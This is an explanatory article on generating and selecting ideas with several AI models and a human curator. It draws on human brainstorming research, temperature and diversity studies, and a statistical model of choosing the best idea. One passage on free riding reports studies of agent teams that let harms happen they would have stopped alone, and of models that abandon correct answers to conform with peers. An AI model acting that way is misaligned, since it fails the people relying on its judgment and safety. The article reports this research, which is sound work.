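# Brainstorming groups as a model for generating and selecting ideas with several AI models and a human curator

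## Brainstorming groups, writers' rooms and teams of language models

Someone who needs a plot for a television episode or an idea for a product can put the same request to several language models (the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and choose from their answers. In a simple version, four models each receive a short brief and return ten ideas. The brief might ask for a product that students who share a dormitory room would buy for under $50. The models are the generators, and their forty ideas form the idea pool. One person, the curator, writes the brief, reads the pool, picks an idea and is responsible for the choice.

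Do four models do better than one good model, which could produce forty ideas just as easily? And are the forty ideas distinct, or mostly variations on a handful? Psychologists have asked much the same about groups of people since the 1950s, and their research on brainstorming is the closest thing to a body of evidence on how to run such a session. Television writing offers a second, practical precedent.

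The American advertising executive Alex Osborn began holding group idea sessions in 1939, frustrated that his employees could not come up with creative campaigns on their own. He had in mind groups of about twelve, experts and novices together, working on a single clearly stated problem. The problem had to call for ideas and not for a verdict: finding a name for a product qualified, deciding whether to marry did not. Feinberg and Nemeth give his four rules in short form, which come down to this:

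1. Produce as many ideas as possible.
2. Do not criticize one another's ideas.
3. Share wild ideas freely.
4. Expand on ideas that others have already offered.

Osborn expected that more ideas would mean better ones, and he postponed criticism to a later stage so that nobody would hold back an odd suggestion. He also claimed that under these rules an ordinary person comes up with "twice as many ideas" in a group as alone (reported in Diehl and Stroebe, 1987, *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*), but most later experiments contradicted this.

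A fair test of the claim needs the same number of people working together as working separately. Researchers might, for example, compare four people who brainstorm together with four who work alone. They merge the lists from the four who work alone and count any repeated idea once. The people working together are called an interactive group, and those working alone are called a nominal group because they are a group in name only. Four models are also a nominal group if they never see one another's lists, and an interactive group if each reads the others' ideas while producing its own.

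A writers' room is a group of two to thirty writers who work out and revise the scripts of a television series together, mostly in the United States. The showrunner, who is the top executive producer and usually also the head writer, has the final say over what goes into the show. The person who curates a pool of ideas from AI models has roughly the same role.

### Quality, novelty, usefulness and diversity

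Suppose the pool for the dormitory brief includes these five ideas:

| Idea | Novelty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp with a built-in phone charger | Low; shops already sell it | High |
| Desk lamp that dims when the roommate falls asleep | Moderate | High |
| Desk lamp that turns redder as a deadline approaches | Moderate | Low |
| Blackout curtain for the bunk of a student who works nights | Low | High, for a few buyers |
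| Pillow filled with breakfast cereal | High | None |

Novelty is how unusual an idea is, and usefulness is how well it serves the purpose in the brief. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) applies the standard definition of creativity to the output of language models. That definition requires both qualities, but calls them originality and effectiveness. The cereal pillow lacks effectiveness, and the charger lamp lacks originality. Quality is the overall grade that a rater gives an idea. It usually combines novelty and usefulness, in proportions that depend on the rater. For example, a manufacturer that needs a product on the shelves by September may well grade the charger lamp highest.

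Diehl and Stroebe distinguish three ways to grade a whole session, by total quality (the sum of all the ratings), average quality, or the number of good ideas, meaning those rated above some cutoff. Forty ideas that average 2.5 on a five-point scale have a higher total (100) than twenty ideas that average 3.5 (70), but either session might contain more good ideas. Diehl and Stroebe prefer to count the good ideas, because total quality mostly depends on the number of ideas and the purpose of brainstorming is to find good ones.

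Diversity is a property of the whole pool rather than of any single idea. A pool of only the three lamps has little diversity, even though two of them are moderately novel. Replacing two of the lamps with the curtain and the pillow raises diversity but probably lowers average usefulness. To measure diversity, researchers often convert each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. They then compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common, and average the results. A lower average means a more diverse pool. Another method is to sort the ideas into categories and count how many the pool covers.

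Prompting can make each idea more novel without giving the curator a more diverse pool. *IDEAFix* (2026), a test of prompts meant to pull models away from obvious answers, found that specific briefs, keywords and prompting strategies made individual ideas rarer. The study usually compared ideas with common knowledge, but to see how alike they were, it also measured each idea's distance from everything the models had produced for the same prompt. By that measure the ideas stayed close together, and they leaned heavily toward digital and technological products.

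### How a language model produces an idea

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. That token joins the text and the step repeats. Franceschelli and Musolesi write the probability of a whole response *x* to a prompt *z* as a product, which spelled out is:

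p(x | z) = p(x₁ | z) × p(x₂ | x₁, z) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, z) × …

An idea is therefore one sample from a distribution that depends on the model's training and the prompt. The first few tokens can determine much of what follows. Once a response to the dormitory brief begins with "A desk lamp", for example, the rest has to be about a desk lamp.

Temperature controls how evenly a model's probabilities are spread across its options. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 a response has a 70 percent chance of mentioning a lamp next, a 20 percent chance of mentioning a curtain and a 10 percent chance of mentioning a pillow. The lamp remains the most likely at any temperature, but the chances become about 91, 7 and 2 percent at 0.5, and about 59, 25 and 16 percent at 1.5.

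Turning up the temperature looks like an easy way to a more varied pool, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used to advise values near 1.0 for creative tasks. The gain turns out to be modest. For product ideas from OpenAI's older model GPT-4o, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) gives an average pairwise similarity of 0.382 at temperature 0. Going to 0.5 made no reliable difference, and going to 1.0 lowered the figure by 0.061. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) went higher and compared the results with people. It took 990 ideas from each source and counted the categories they covered and the distinct combinations they formed:

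| Source of 990 ideas | Categories | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Model at temperature 1.0 | 22 | 89 |
| Model at temperature 1.5 | 23 | 97 |
| People | 28 | 209 |

The model trailed the human participants by 120 combinations, and raising the temperature by half a point reduced that gap by 8. At temperature 2.0, the output was often too garbled to categorize.

Results for fiction are similar. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) generated stories with a set of OLMo models at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, combined with four values of top-p, a setting that discards the least likely tokens before the draw. Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature appreciably changed only one model, a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), whose score for similarity among its own stories fell from 99.2 to 76.9. The study's explanation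 is that the later stages of training distort a model's probabilities so that temperature has little effect. This is plausible. If one of two continuations already has a 99 percent chance, a temperature of 1.5 lowers it only to about 96 percent.

Users can no longer change the temperature of several leading models. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5, and according to its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the restriction also applies to those two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has no temperature setting either, as *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* notes.

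The user can still change the context, which is all the text the model takes in before it produces the next token: instructions, the brief, any documents, earlier messages and the response so far. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts a context of up to a million tokens, enough for several novels.

Two fresh sessions of one model with the same brief have the same parameters and the same context, so they draw from the same distribution. Their answers will usually differ, but only through random sampling. Two people given the same brief also bring different experiences to it. One of them may have shared a room for a year with a nursing student who worked nights, and so may think of the blackout curtain first. A model will suggest the curtain often only if its training made that idea likely or if something in the context points toward it. The curator can add such context with a persona (an invented identity,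 here the nursing student) or a problem that a real student described. Using a different model changes the parameters as well, although models from different companies learn from much of the same web text.

The form of the request matters for the same reason. If a model lists ten ideas in one session, the first nine are in its context when it starts on the tenth, so it can avoid them. In ten fresh sessions, it generates each idea without the others in context, and the lamp may come up six times. But having the earlier ideas in context doesn't fully prevent repetition. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* also explicitly told models to avoid the stories they had already produced, and the new stories still resembled the old ones.

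### Agents and the text that passes between them

An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and a way to exchange messages with other agents. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe how it works as a loop. A program gives the model the user's request, the latest observation and a summary of earlier steps. The model then generates reasoning and an action. The program carries out the action and includes the result in the model's next context. In a team of agents, that result can be a message from another agent.

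When two agents hold a discussion, a program copies text from one model's output into the other's context. The second agent receives nothing else from the first, but every token it generates afterwards depends partly on that text. If one agent proposes a desk lamp, the proposal can make later ideas more likely to involve lamps, or it can prompt a refinement that neither agent would have reached alone.

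Designers can decide whose work each agent reads, and in what role, separately from choosing the models and settings. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that a plain group of agents produced more diverse ideas than a group with a leader at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0.

OpenAI's *Model guidance* describes a ready-made version of such a team, a beta feature in which one instance of GPT-5.6 coordinates several subagents in parallel and combines their results. OpenAI presents it as a way to speed up and improve complex tasks that divide cleanly into independent parts. Brainstorming seems to fit that description until someone has to choose among the ideas.

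### Generating and selecting

Generating ideas and choosing among them are separate tasks, and a setup can do one well and the other badly. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) reviews experiments that added a selection step to test whether participants could identify their best ideas. Participants preferred feasible ideas to original ones. A curator with the same preference would choose the charger lamp from the dormitory pool, and would probably still choose it if a fifth model added ten strange but excellent ideas. A more discerning curator would still be limited by the pool, because a curator can choose only from the ideas the models propose.

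In these setups, the number of distinct ideas and the similarity between them describe generation, while whether the chosen idea was among the best in the pool describes selection. An experiment that reports only the quality of the final choice does not show whether a bad result came from a lack of good ideas or from a failure to choose one.

Models can also help select ideas. A judge is a model that scores, ranks or filters ideas, often before the curator sees any of them. The coordinating instance in OpenAI's feature does something similar when it combines the subagents' results, because the curator won't see the ideas it leaves out unless the curator has also kept the subagents' separate lists.

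## Why people brainstorming together produce fewer ideas, and which causes apply to models

In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block at Yale University were the first to test Osborn's claim that people think of twice as many ideas in a group as they do alone. Twelve groups of four men brainstormed together, and 48 other men worked alone on the same problems. The researchers then sorted those 48 at random into twelve nominal groups. Diehl and Stroebe report that the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the interactive groups.

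Diehl and Stroebe list 22 such comparisons, the last from 1984. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all experiments with pairs, found no difference. This fits Rietzschel's doctoral thesis on how people generate and select ideas, *From Quantity to Quality* (2005), which describes how the loss grows with group size.

Nominal groups had higher total quality in all six studies that measured it, which was likely given their longer lists of ideas. Average quality showed no consistent pattern, and some studies got different results for different topics or participants. So people brainstorming together mainly produce fewer ideas, including fewer good ones, and there is little sign that their ideas are worse on average.

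Mullen, Johnson and Salas pooled the experiments in a 1991 meta-analysis and also found that interactive groups were much less productive. In asking why group brainstorming remains so popular, Byron quotes their conclusion that its popularity is "unequivocally and substantively misguided".

### Free riding, fear of judgment and waiting

Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for the loss. Free riding means people contribute less because they expect others to do the work, or because nobody will know who contributed what. Evaluation apprehension is the fear of a bad reaction, which leads people to keep ideas to themselves even when the rules forbid criticism. Production blocking is the loss of ideas when group members must wait and listen while someone else speaks.

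Experiment 1 tested the free-riding explanation. Forty-eight high-school students, alone or in groups of four, had 15 minutes to suggest ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". The researchers told half the students that each person's output would be compared with another individual's, and the rest that only the combined output of four people would be looked at. If free riding caused the loss, the promise of individual comparison should have closed most of the gap between interactive and nominal groups.

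| Average number of different ideas | Individual output compared | Only pooled output compared |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive groups | 32.3 | 23.7 |
| Nominal groups | 84.3 | 64.7 |

Both kinds of group produced more ideas when members expected to be compared individually, so some free riding probably did occur. But interactive groups whose members expected this still produced only half as many ideas as nominal groups whose members did not. Whether members worked together or apart accounted for 83 percent of the variation in output, and the instructions for about 8 percent. Average ratings of the ideas' originality and feasibility barely differed between conditions, but with individual comparison, nominal groups had 13.3 good ideas and interactive groups 3.0.

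In Experiment 2, on evaluation apprehension, 36 psychology students brainstormed alone. Some sat in front of a one-way mirror and heard that judges behind it would rate their ideas. Others faced a video camera and heard that psychology classes would watch the tape. Each of these groups averaged about 26 ideas per topic, while students without an audience averaged about 47. The drop was as clear for ways to improve life in the suburbs as for controversial topics, such as how to reduce the number of guest workers, although Diehl and Stroebe had expected it only for the controversial ones. Fear of judgment can evidently suppress ideas, but because everyone worked alone, the experiment could not show that this fear explains why groups produce fewer.

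Experiment 3 therefore compared interactive and nominal groups with and without an audience. If members of an interactive group already worry about one another's opinions, outside judges should make little difference to them but a large difference to people working alone. Among students who expected individual comparison, the audience cut the output of nominal groups from 102 ideas to 66 and that of interactive groups from 52.5 to 40. Among those who expected only pooled assessment, the audience had little effect. The larger drop in nominal groups fits the prediction, but each figure is an average of just two groups, and the audience's effects on the two kinds of group did not differ reliably in the statistical test. Diehl and Stroebe acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

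Nobody can remove turn-taking from a spoken discussion, so in Experiment 4 Diehl and Stroebe imposed it on people in separate rooms. They asked 60 students, in groups of four, for ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. In three of the five conditions, the students sat in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of four lights, one per member. When a member spoke, a sensor switched on that person's light in every room, and the light went off after 1.5 seconds of silence. In two of these three conditions, students could speak only when no one else's light was on. In one of those two, they also heard the others through earphones.

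| Condition | Had to wait for a turn | Heard the others | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group in one room | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | No | No | 102.7 |
| Ordinary individual sessions | No | No | 106.0 |

The students who had to wait produced about half as many ideas as those who did not, and whether they had to wait accounted for 96 percent of the variation between conditions. Differences among the three waiting conditions were not statistically reliable. The students with lights and no earphones knew that the other members couldn't hear them, yet they did no better than an ordinary group. This is evidence against evaluation apprehension as the cause, and it also makes distraction from listening a less likely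 explanation.

Talk filled only 73 percent of the session in the ordinary groups, and students in every condition rated the time as sufficient. This is evidence against the explanation that groups produce fewer ideas because four people sharing 15 minutes have less time to speak than four people with 15 minutes each. Diehl and Stroebe suggest instead that someone alone in a room feels obliged to keep producing ideas, while a group member can relax and let others talk.

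More evidence for blocking comes from *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), a US Air Force captain's thesis that varied blocking and outside evaluation among 171 students in groups of three. Groups with little blocking produced significantly more ideas, and outside evaluation did no significant harm. Mullen and colleagues instead concluded from their meta-analysis that social pressure explained the results better than turn-taking did, because the loss was larger when an experimenter was present and when participants spoke into a tape recorder instead of writing. Stroebe and Diehl answered that every interactive group in the meta-analysis took turns and no nominal group did. Comparing groups with and without an experimenter can show what makes the loss bigger or smaller, but not how much of it comes from taking turns. Their reply seems right, because only an experiment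 that adds or removes the waiting can separate its effect from those of everything else that happens in a group.

### How waiting interrupts the search of memory

In *How the group affects the mind* (2006), Nijstad and Stroebe use a model of memory search to explain why people produce so many fewer ideas when they have to wait a few seconds. The model treats brainstorming as a series of searches, each with two stages. In the first, knowledge activation, the problem or an earlier idea is a cue that brings related knowledge to mind. In the second, idea production, the person turns that knowledge into ideas. When a search yields nothing, the person tries again with another cue, and gives up after too many failures.

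Someone working on the dormitory brief might remember being woken by a roommate, which could quickly lead to ideas such as a blackout curtain, a vibrating alarm and a lamp that dims by itself. In a group, this person has to keep the curtain idea in mind until the current speaker finishes. People can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, so this leaves little room for the alarm and the lamp, and the memory that prompted them may fade. After speaking, the person has to search their memory again, so taking turns interferes with both finding memories and developing ideas from them.

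To test this, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003), in *Production blocking and idea generation*, simulated turn-taking in three experiments in which a computer made individuals wait before entering their ideas. Relatively long delays made people less likely to produce related ideas one after another. Unpredictable delays made them less flexible in moving between kinds of ideas. Speakers in a real discussion face both problems, because other people's turns vary in length and nobody knows exactly when the next opening will come.

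The same account gives a reason to let people see one another's ideas. Someone else's suggestion can activate knowledge that a person would not have reached alone. For example, a student who has never worked nights may start thinking about sleep once another member mentions it. A group discussion provides such cues but prevents people from acting on them promptly. Stroebe and colleagues note that, without blocking, seeing other people's ideas might improve the quality of ideas as well as their number, and that this possibility led researchers to study quality.

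The model also helps explain why group brainstorming stays popular even though people produce fewer ideas that way. Failed searches for ideas are unpleasant, and group members notice fewer of them because someone else is usually talking. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports the researchers' suggestion that group work gives "a sense of continuous activity", so members feel productive even when they contribute nothing. Some may also later mistake other people's ideas for their own.

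### Writing and typing instead of speaking

Group members can avoid waiting to speak by writing down their ideas instead. In brainwriting, they all write at the same time and pass the sheets around, so everyone can read the others' ideas without listening to a speaker. Diehl and Stroebe cite tentative support from a 1974 experiment by Street, in which groups of three produced more when each member wrote down his or her own ideas instead of dictating them to a recorder. *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* recommends written or computer-based exchange on theoretical grounds. Its computer simulations of memory suggest that groups can reach ideas that people working alone are less likely to find. It also recommends mixed groups and alternating between solitary and group work.

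In electronic brainstorming, everyone types at once, often anonymously, and sees the others' ideas on screen, so nobody has to wait for a turn. *Group Size Effects in Electronic Brainstorming* (Dennis and Williams, 2008) defines synergy as one person's idea triggering another that nobody would otherwise have had, and cognitive interference as other people's ideas disrupting a person's own thinking. Typing may also be slower than speaking. A group beats the same people working alone only if the synergy exceeds the remaining losses.

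Researchers disagreed sharply about this in 1999. *Electronic Brainstorming: The Illusion of Productivity* reports an experiment comparing people who worked alone, spoke in a group, typed to a group anonymously or typed to a group under their own names. It included new and established groups, and more and less sensitive topics, to test the software in conditions that should favor it. Anonymity, for example, should help most when a topic is embarrassing. Overall, the nominal groups, whose members worked alone, significantly outperformed all three kinds of interactive group. They did at least as well even in the conditions that should have favored the software. The paper argues that organizations like group brainstorming because it feels productive, and that researchers may have been misled by the same feeling.

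Dennis and Valacich replied in *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming* that the illusion of productivity did exist in small groups, which would do no worse and possibly better as nominal groups, with members working alone. For large groups, they cited experiments from 1992 and 1994 and argued that electronic brainstorming had clear benefits over both speaking and working alone. Their opponents, who counted groups of nine or more as large, answered in *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* that neither the theory nor the data was enough to establish such an advantage.

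An advantage for large groups is at least plausible. When twelve people work alone on one brief, many of them will write down the same obvious ideas, which researchers count only once when they merge the lists. People who share a screen can skip ideas that are already on it. A group of four has less duplication to avoid and fewer ideas to build on. Both sides in the dispute agree on small groups, so the human evidence offers a curator with four generators little reason to expect a gain from showing them all the same screen.

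Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) adapts this to teams of people who use a language model. Each person first works with the model in private and submits the results to a shared pool. The model then removes clues to who wrote what, gives the ideas a uniform format and groups near-duplicates before discussion begins. This process is meant to reduce blocking, evaluation apprehension and the influence of high-status members, which are all problems among the people in the team.

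### Which causes apply to models

Teams of AI agents may not have the same problems as groups of people, so each cause has to be considered separately. *Beyond Brainstorming* (2025), a study of scientific ideas from teams of models, introduces its question with production blocking and evaluation apprehension, and asks whether a collaborative system can overcome its "inherent process losses". The evidence it cites for those losses is about people. That evidence is a reasonable source of things to test in teams of models, but it doesn't show that the losses are inherent in them.

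Waiting for a turn is the main reason people produce fewer ideas in groups, but this loss has no real counterpart in models. A language model does nothing between calls, and its next response starts from whatever text the program supplies. If the program returns an agent's notes after an hour, the text is unchanged. Agents that take turns need more time than agents that run in parallel, but the delay does not make them lose ideas. This follows from how the software works. The closest equivalent to forgetting is when a program summarizes a long transcript and leaves out some ideas. A curator can guard against this by saving the original lists.

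The number of ideas is also a less useful measure for models. A student in Tübingen stopped when nothing more came to mind, but a model will usually return ten or forty ideas, whichever the brief asks for. The number of different ideas left after the curator merges duplicates can still fall. The comparison with people may overstate how well a nominal group of models does on this measure, because four sessions of one model with the same brief draw from the same distribution, while four students draw on different memories. The two-to-one advantage in Experiment 4 therefore doesn't predict how much a curator gains by keeping models apart.

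**Reading what others have written.** Agents that share a transcript can read one another's ideas without having to wait. Experiment 4 had no equivalent condition for people. The closest human match is electronic brainstorming, but a person at a keyboard can ignore the screen for a while, whereas anything in a model's context can influence what it writes.

That influence may help, much as a cue activates knowledge in Nijstad and Stroebe's account, or it may only lead agents to suggest more desk lamps. The resemblance to human memory is an analogy, but researchers have measured a loss of variety in discussions between agents. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* attributes this loss mainly to how agents interact rather than to a lack of ability in the underlying models. The loss differs from production blocking and requires a different remedy. Faster turns or parallel calls will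 not help if every agent still reads the same transcript before writing, so the curator would have to change what each agent reads, or when.

**Fear of judgment.** Experiment 2 worked because students cared what judges and classmates might think of them. Nothing in the studies of models shows a comparable fear, but a model may still drop an unusual idea of its own to follow a message that appears to come from a senior colleague. This deference would have the same effect on the pool of ideas as evaluation apprehension has in people, though its cause may be quite different.

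In a 1969 experiment described by Diehl and Stroebe, Collaros and Anderson told some groups that all the other members had experience with brainstorming, told others that one unidentified member did, and gave the rest no such information. The groups that believed everyone else was an expert produced the fewest ideas. Members of both kinds of group with supposed experts reported feeling more inhibited and more reluctant to offer ideas than members of the groups given no information. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, teams of agents with expert roles and a hierarchy likewise produced less varied proposals than teams of junior researchers. The paper suggests that junior agents probably align with the leader, but this is an interpretation, because the study measured the variety of the proposals rather than deference. Collaros and Anderson could ask participants whether they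 had felt inhibited, but agents' answers to that question might not explain their behavior.

A curator could run a version of Experiment 2 in a few minutes. Half the sessions would get the plain brief, and the other half would get the same brief plus a sentence saying that a panel of experts will rate every idea. A difference in the number of unusual ideas would show that the added sentence has an effect, whatever the reason. The sentence might increase that number, since it could also act as a prompt for originality.

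**Free riding.** People save effort when they think nobody will notice or that others will do the job anyway. As evidence for the second reason, Diehl and Stroebe cite an experiment by Harkins and Petty in which people wrote uses for an object on cards and dropped them into a common box, so nobody could tell who had written which card. Participants who believed that each member had a different object still produced more than those who believed that everyone had the same one. A model has no evident reason to avoid effort, but its training text includes many examples of people leaving work to others, so a prompt that mentions teammates could lead to shorter or less careful answers.

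Two studies measure something similar, though not in brainstorming. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) measures whether agents in a team let a harm happen that they would have stopped alone. It calls this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders, and treats it as one way a team can go wrong even when each agent has had safety training. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, use the term "cognitive loafing" for models that gave up correct answers when the prompt described peers who favored a wrong one. Two of the three models they tested got much worse, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. Because the peers were wrong by design, the experiment is closer to a test of conformity than to Harkins and Petty's experiment with cards. Its tasks also had correct answers, unlike a request for product ideas.

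To test for free riding among generators, the curator would need to keep the model, the brief and the requested number of ideas the same, and vary only whether the instructions say that three other agents are working on the same problem. The agents should not see each other's lists, because reading them could also affect the results. If the sessions that mention teammates produced fewer distinct ideas, or less developed ones, that would be evidence of something like free riding. Based on Harkins and Petty's result, the curator could then try giving each agent a different part of the problem, such as sleep, storage or shared meals.

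## Deciding what the session should produce: the best idea and a varied pool

The experiments on human groups mostly counted ideas. But a manufacturer that can afford to develop only one dormitory product needs one idea that will sell, and a high count matters less. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, argue that most organizations would rather have one outstanding idea among 99 bad ones than a hundred decent ones. A factory has the opposite preference for the units it makes because it must sell or scrap every one, while a curator who discards a bad idea loses only the time spent reading it.

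What the session should produce affects which generator is better. Suppose one model reliably returns ideas that deserve a 6 out of 10, and another returns mostly 3s and an occasional 9. The second has a lower average but is the better source for anyone who can spot the 9. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* concludes that in innovation "variance is your friend". It compares ideas to financial options, which can't be worth less than zero because the holder can drop them.

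The average quality of the ideas matters more when few or no ideas are rejected. An app that sends each user one suggestion without human review delivers a typical idea from its model. A television series that needs twenty plots and has thirty to choose from will use most of them.

Other curators need a portfolio of several ideas to develop side by side. An idea at this stage is a paragraph of text, and its value depends on things nobody knows yet, such as what the product will cost to make. Girotra and colleagues give this uncertainty as one reason organizations usually invest in a few of their best ideas rather than just one. Five lamps would make a poor portfolio because all five would fail if students turned out not to want lamps.

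### Teams and hybrid groups

Girotra and colleagues compared two ways of organizing a session, using 44 students from a product design course at the University of Pennsylvania who worked in groups of four. In the team condition, each group spent 30 minutes together. In the hybrid condition, the students spent 10 minutes alone and ranked their own ideas, then spent 20 minutes together sharing those ideas and adding new ones. In both conditions, the group then had five minutes to agree on a ranking of its five best ideas. Every student worked under both conditions, once on sports products and once on products for dormitories and apartments.

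The sessions produced 443 ideas. A panel of 41 MBA students scored their business value, and 88 college students scored how likely they were to buy the products, both on a scale from 1 to 10. Each idea received at least 20 ratings from the MBA students and 44 from the college students.

| Average | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.45 | 11.82 |
| Business value of all ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 |
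| Business value of the five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Business value of the five ideas the group picked | 4.63 | 4.77 |
| Purchase intent for all ideas | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Purchase intent for the five best ideas | 6.20 | 5.30 |
| Purchase intent for the five ideas the group picked | 4.95 | 4.63 |

Hybrid groups produced 2.4 times as many ideas as teams (the article's text rounds this up to "about three times"), and their ideas were slightly better on average. Their advantage was about three times as large for the five best ideas as for the average idea. Part of that larger advantage comes from having more ideas, since five ideas are the top 18 percent of a hybrid group's list but the top 42 percent of a team's. The variation in quality within a group did not reliably differ between the conditions.

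The hybrid groups lost most of their advantage when they chose among their ideas. Their five best ideas averaged 6.03 for business value, but the five they picked averaged 4.63, no better than a random draw from their own list. They kept a modest lead over teams in purchase intent but had none in business value. Group rankings correlated with the panels' rankings at 0.16 to 0.18 for hybrid groups and 0.08 to 0.10 for teams. Girotra and colleagues conclude that hybrid groups are better judges. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation was reliably above zero for hybrid groups and not for teams, which does not establish that the two differ. They also found that the rankings students made alone predicted quality better than either kind of group ranking.

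The experiment also tested Osborn's advice to expand on other people's ideas. Coders compared each idea with the one before it on three features, such as the type of product and its main benefit. Consecutive ideas were more alike in teams, but building on the previous idea did not lead to more or better ideas, and in one analysis it lowered their quality. Because the coders compared only consecutive ideas, they would have missed a student improving an idea from ten minutes earlier. The result is therefore stronger evidence against staying on a topic than against building on ideas in general.

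One reason for caution about the whole comparison is that MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* describes an earlier draft of the same paper with the opposite result, in which teams "significantly" outperformed hybrid groups at producing the best ideas. Decades of other experiments also found that people write more ideas when they spend time alone, but there is less evidence for the claim about the best ideas.

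### What the chosen idea is worth

Girotra and colleagues name four factors that determine how good the selected ideas will be: the average quality of the ideas, their number, how much their quality varies, and the group's ability to recognize the good ones. Their proofs treat each idea as an independent draw. A simple model based on the normal distribution can combine all four factors in one formula and also allow for ideas that tend to succeed or fail together.

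1. Let the quality of idea *i* be mean + *s* × (√ρ × *C* + √(1−ρ) × *Uᵢ*). *C* is luck that the whole pool shares, such as how much students want lamps when every idea is a lamp. *Uᵢ* is the part that belongs to idea *i* alone. Both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Each idea's quality then has standard deviation *s*, and the qualities of any two ideas have correlation ρ.
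2. *C* moves every idea up or down by the same amount, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them, and it averages out to zero over many sessions. The differences a selector can use have a spread of *s* × √(1−ρ).
3. The selector gives each idea a score, also on a standard normal scale, that has correlation *r* with *Uᵢ*. Among ideas with score *z*, the average value of *Uᵢ* is *r* × *z*.
4. The selector takes the idea with the highest of *N* scores. If *e(N)* is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws, the chosen idea's own part averages *r* × *e(N)*.

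Putting these together gives:

expected quality of the chosen idea = mean + *r* × *s* × √(1−ρ) × *e(N)*

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the exact integral for *e(N)*. For the maximum, it is *N* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)ᴺ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x*, where φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the area under it to the left of *x*. The result is about 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

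The accuracy *r* is 1 for a perfect selector and 0 for one who picks at random. In a similar normal model, *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) shows that adding noise to the selector's assessments always lowers the correlation between those assessments and true value. If the random error is as large as the real differences between ideas, *r* is about 0.71.

Suppose that ideas average 5 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1:

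| Number of ideas | Correlation ρ | Accuracy *r* | Expected quality of the chosen idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 6.54 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 7.51 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.77 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.25 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.62 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.8 | 7.01 |

With perfect selection, 100 ideas at a correlation of 0.5 yield an expected best idea of 6.77. Sixteen independent ideas would do as well, because *e(16)* is about 1.77.

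The last three rows compare two ways to improve on a mediocre selector. Going from 100 independent ideas to 1,000 at an accuracy of 0.5 adds 0.37 points. Keeping the 100 ideas and raising accuracy to 0.8 adds 0.75. Matching that gain at an accuracy of 0.5 would take about 20,000 ideas.

The groups in the 2010 experiment were far less accurate than that. If *r* is roughly 0.18, a selector choosing from 1,000 independent ideas would pick one 0.58 standard deviations above the average, about as good as a perfect selector's pick from two ideas. Models make it easy to raise *N*, but that helps such a selector less than improving the other factors would.

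More variance in quality helps only if whoever selects can tell better ideas from worse ones. If *r* is 0, or if there is only one idea, the expected quality of the chosen idea is just the mean. With 100 independent ideas and an accuracy of 0.5, raising the spread from 1 to 1.4 adds half a point, so an instruction that does this helps overall as long as the stranger ideas lower the average by less than that.

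Correlation between ideas also harms a portfolio. The average quality of five randomly picked ideas has a standard deviation of 0.45 if the ideas are independent and 0.77 if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more ideas can't bring the standard deviation below 0.71, because the variation they share doesn't average out.

The model leaves out several things that matter in a real session:

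- **The selector gets tired.** The formula keeps *r* constant as the pool grows, but a person who reads 1,000 descriptions probably judges each less carefully than one who reads 100. If accuracy fell from 0.5 to below 0.39, the larger pool would give a worse result.
- **Errors can be shared.** A judge that overrates lamps makes the same mistake about every lamp, so its top ten may all be lamps. The formula assumes that errors are independent.
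- **Quality may not follow a bell curve.** If a rare hit sells a hundred times as much as a typical product, number and spread matter more than the formula suggests.
- **Pools have clusters.** Twelve lamps and five curtains do not have one correlation between them, and generators may also differ in their averages and spreads.

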